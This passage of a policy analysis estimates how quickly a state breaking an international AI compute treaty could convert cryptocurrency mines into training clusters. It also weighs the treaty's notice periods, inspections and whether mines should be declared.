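| Denton, with every stage taking 50% longer | 10–11 | 29 |
| Denton, with every stage in half the time | 3–4 | 12 |
| Air-cooled retrofit at IREN's pace | 7 | 24 |
| Fast air-cooled retrofit of a 300 MW mine | 3 | 14 |
| 100,000 H100s after four months, as in Memphis | 4 | 13–14 |

The calculation for IREN's pace starts with 11 MW of IT power after seven months and adds 7 MW a month. The fast retrofit is hypothetical and assumes a mine with sound halls and a stock of servers, which allow 10 MW after three months and another 20 MW a month up to 200 MW. No company has converted a mine that quickly, although the required rate of about 500 chips a day is within the range that CoreWeave managed at Denton.

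The fast retrofit beats Denton by seven months despite having older chips and a smaller finished site. It starts earlier and grows steadily, while Denton gained most of its capacity near the end. An equally early start is not enough at IREN's pace, because the cluster stays small for too long.

Building time is only part of the delay under a high cap. In the Memphis case, the chips are in place after four months and then have to run for another nine and a half. A state could shorten the computing time only by running more chips at once, which would require more power.

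### How the cap changes what a mine is worth

A state would hardly need a mine to exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s would pass it in 29 days and use about 2 MW of gross power, which an ordinary factory may already have. A single small mine would be more than enough, so the main constraint is how soon the state can get the first rack running. But the state would have to keep expanding the site to train a model worth breaking a treaty for.

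Some proposals also limit the speed of a cluster. According to the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would prohibit anything above 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre anything above 10^20. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, those limits correspond to 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, or about 20 and 195 MW of gross power. A single large mine could therefore power a cluster that exceeds either limit. The state would violate the limit as soon as it switched on enough connected chips, so converting the mine would again take up almost all of the breakout time.

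A limit on total training compute is different because a state can divide the work between chips and time as it likes. Reaching 10^27 FLOP takes about 29 million H100-days, which is 289 days with 100,000 H100s or 56 days with the 513,000 that 1 GW of mines could power. Denton's chips would take more than three years to train a model of 10^28 FLOP. The low American case, 5 GW of large mines, could do the same work in under four months if the state had 2.6 million H100s to put there and could make the sites work together. At this scale, total power and the number of chips matter more than how quickly the first hall opens.

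Better training methods would shorten the time a state needs. Finke points out that a limit on computing power does not stop progress in data and algorithms. If such progress cut the necessary computation tenfold during a treaty, a state could use 10^26 FLOP to train a model that once took 10^27. On Denton's schedule, it would have that model about six months sooner.

### Where a state could move faster than a company

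A government can take over a mine in a day, while a company has to buy the site or negotiate a lease with a landlord. The government could also waive permits like those that have delayed the project at Moses Lake. These powers would mostly speed up the start of a project, because crews would still have to do the physical work. They might do it badly if the state also skipped electrical inspections.

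Leaving out backup power would save more time at the end, during commissioning, which takes Core Scientific about 90 days per hall. If we assume a state could cut that to 30 days and avoid three months of design changes, a project like Denton would open its first large hall in about nine months instead of 14. That is close to the 10 months Galaxy may have needed at Helios, so it seems possible without extreme assumptions.

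Preparing halls in advance would make a much bigger difference. A state could finish the cooling, wiring and network in a former mine before it broke the treaty, perhaps as an ordinary commercial project. Its breakout time would then include only moving the chips, testing them and training the model.

A prepared 300 MW mine would have room for 154,000 H100s. If crews installed 560 chips a day, roughly CoreWeave's best sustained pace at Denton, the state would pass 10^27 FLOP in nearly 11 months. At 2,000 a day, which CoreWeave achieved at least once, it would take seven and a half months. With ten prepared 100 MW mines and a separate crew installing 560 chips a day at each, it would take about 102 days. This last figure assumes, optimistically, that the state could train one model across all ten sites without losing speed.

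Companies also create prepared halls without meaning to. In March 2026 Core Scientific had about 170 MW of IT power in halls that were energized but not yet billed to customers, enough for about 130,000 H100s. A treaty that stopped the growth of AI could leave many more halls finished but empty. They would still have power and cooling, and a government in breakout would be an obvious buyer.

### Where it would be slower

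A state that had openly broken a treaty would lose some of its suppliers. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans, and allows cyberattacks and military strikes on AI sites as a last resort. Sanctions would hurt a country that imports its switchgear and cooling equipment, such as Paraguay, far more than China, which makes its own. Sanctions would also matter less if the state had already stockpiled the equipment.

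The draft treaty's deadlines are much shorter than the time a conversion takes. A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Once the treaty's Executive Council calls for an inspection of a suspected site, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. If rivals noticed a project like Denton when its foundations went in, they would have about a year to act before the first large hall opened, but they would not have that warning if a hall had already been prepared.

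A mine with a single transmission line is especially vulnerable to military action, because one strike could end a training run. A state could reduce this risk by spreading its chips over several sites, but then it would have to connect them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov, which concluded that 23 large data centers, together drawing 10 GW, could feasibly train a model over 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable.

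Those sites would average 435 MW. American mines above 100 MW average perhaps 250 MW, and many are far from the main fiber routes. The study shows that a scattered cluster could work, but a state would have to lay the cables first. Most other countries have smaller mines, so they would need more sites for the same power.

Labor and cooling equipment limit how many conversions can happen at once. Core Scientific's 590 MW program employed an average of 3,300 workers in 2025. Scaled in proportion, 1 GW of mines would need about 3,700 workers, which most large countries could find. All 10 GW in the middle American case would need 37,000, many of them electricians and pipefitters with data center experience. The Memphis build suggests that mobile chillers would run out much sooner than workers, so ten mines probably couldn't all be converted on the fast schedule that might work for one.

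### Why use a mine at all?

The main objection is that a government in breakout doesn't need cryptocurrency mines. It could keep using the data centers where its chips already are, or take power from smelters, steelworks and other large customers. If power is easy to find elsewhere, mines add little to the danger.

The objection is right about existing data centers. If the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips each used 1.3 kilowatts, they would need about 26 GW of IT power. Nearly all of them presumably have that power already, since companies that buy chips have a strong reason to run them. All American mines together could add about 6.7 GW. Moving a chip from a working data center to a converted mine takes time and gains nothing unless the state expects to lose the old site. Ordinary data centers also use more electricity than mines do. Pilz and Heim put cryptocurrency mining at about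 a third of the data center industry's energy consumption in 2023.

Cryptocurrency mines have advantages over other industrial power customers. Their wiring already supplies rows of densely packed machines, with medium-voltage cables running to every hall. A smelter may have an equally large substation, but much of the equipment behind it converts the power to direct current for the furnaces, and crews would have to clear out the metalworking equipment that fills the buildings.

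Mines are also cheap to switch off. If a mine earns $62 per megawatt-hour, as a fairly efficient one did in November 2026, and pays $45 for its power, shutting down 1 GW of mines for a year would cost the owners about $150 million. The economy would lose no useful product, because miners elsewhere would collect the same coins. An aluminum smelter uses about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, so its output is worth $200 per megawatt-hour at an assumed price of $2,800 a tonne. Shutting it down would reduce the supply of metal to factories, and the smelter could be seriously damaged if its furnaces cool and the metal inside solidifies.

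Because of these advantages, mines are the second-best place for a state to look for power, after existing data centers, but they aren't essential. A determined government could accept the loss of one smelter and use its power instead. Mines would mainly help a state that has more chips than its powered data halls can hold.

### Notice of withdrawal

Finke bases a four-month notice period for leaving the treaty on a scenario in which a country outside it, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building a site for them. Members must be able to leave and resume their own work before that country catches up, so the notice period should be no longer than the time the country needs to build the site. Four months is short compared with the notice periods in 86 international agreements, falling at the 28th percentile.

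If that country could convert a mine in less than four months, Finke's notice period would be too long, because the members would still be waiting to leave when their rival started training. None of the conversions with known dates was nearly that fast. A hall prepared in advance could be ready for training in well under four months, but so could any empty data center.

If the departing member is itself planning a breakout, notice instead serves to warn the other members, and longer notice gives them more time to respond. Four months would cover less than half the time a normal conversion takes, but the others could also respond during training. Even at the pace of the Memphis build, a state that started work on the day it gave notice would need over 13 months to pass 10^27 FLOP at the slower training rate. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it would pass the cap within days of getting its first chips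 running.

A longer notice period is not necessarily safer, because a state could use it to prepare. With 12 months' notice and no restrictions on construction, it could announce its departure, convert a mine openly and have the first hall nearly finished by the day it was free to train. Scher and colleagues address this by requiring a departing state to spend the 12 months removing its AI chips from the country or permanently disabling them, so a state that complied would have none to install in a mine. Other members must also be able to certify that the state will be unable to train dangerous models afterward.

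Neither rule restrains a government that cheats. In that case, what matters is how long others have to respond after detecting a violation. In Gan's example, an agreement stops being worthwhile once this window falls below 6.9 months, which happens about 19 months into the pause. The example assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, or grows 16-fold in two years. Mines could supply only a small part of the power needed for that growth.

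Neither Gan's calculation nor Finke's includes mines. Gan's model has only one quantity for compute, so a shortage of powered sites cannot slow the cheater down, and adding mines would not change the result. A more complete estimate would track chips and powered sites separately and, at each date, use whichever supports less compute.

### Should a treaty require states to declare their mines?

The draft by Scher and colleagues already nearly covers mines. In the first ten days, inspectors would investigate all sites with unusually high power consumption, such as aluminum smelters and desalination plants. Any mine big enough to matter for a high cap would fit that description.

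Later checks would be harder to carry out. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, while EIA found 137 mining sites in the United States. Visiting each site once would take nearly seven years and leave no inspections for anything else. Each inspection also needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. On a plain reading, either government could block a visit to one of its own mines. The draft lets both gather intelligence independently, but satellites and informants are a poor substitute for on-site inspections.

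Routine declarations would help with this. A state could report the location, gross power and current use of each mine above a certain size, and accept regular visits that don't count toward the quota. Judging by EIA's figures, a threshold of 100 MW would require the United States to declare roughly 25 to 40 sites. That threshold would suit a cap of 10^27 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a 2 MW site is enough for a violation, and no list of mines that small could be complete.

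Declared mines would be unusually easy to check while running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that outsiders can confirm the results of cryptocurrency mining quickly and with near-certainty. An inspector could give a mine a fresh piece of data and ask for hashes below a set target. The mine would need a predictable number of guesses, on average, to find each hash, and the inspector could check it with a single calculation. A 100 MW mine with machines at 20 joules per terahash should compute about 5 exahashes per second. If it computed only 3, about 40 MW would be going somewhere else.

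The inspector would have to know which machines the mine used, since the best need less than half as much power per guess as old ones. Electricity records could not replace the test because, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe, the size of a load does not show that it is AI.

The test is useless for a mine that has been switched off, and idle mines are the ones with spare power. The declaration would have to cover the buildings at these mines. Inspectors could record whether a hall had liquid cooling, high-density power distribution or a training network, and return when the owner reported construction work. The same rule should apply to finished AI halls without chips. An empty hall would not exceed Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which applies to chips, but it could shorten a state's breakout time by most of a year.

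Declarations would work worst in China, where an honest list would have to include gigawatts of mines that the government does not officially acknowledge. Beijing might prefer to close the mines, but that would help only if the grid companies also removed the transformers or gave the connections to other customers.
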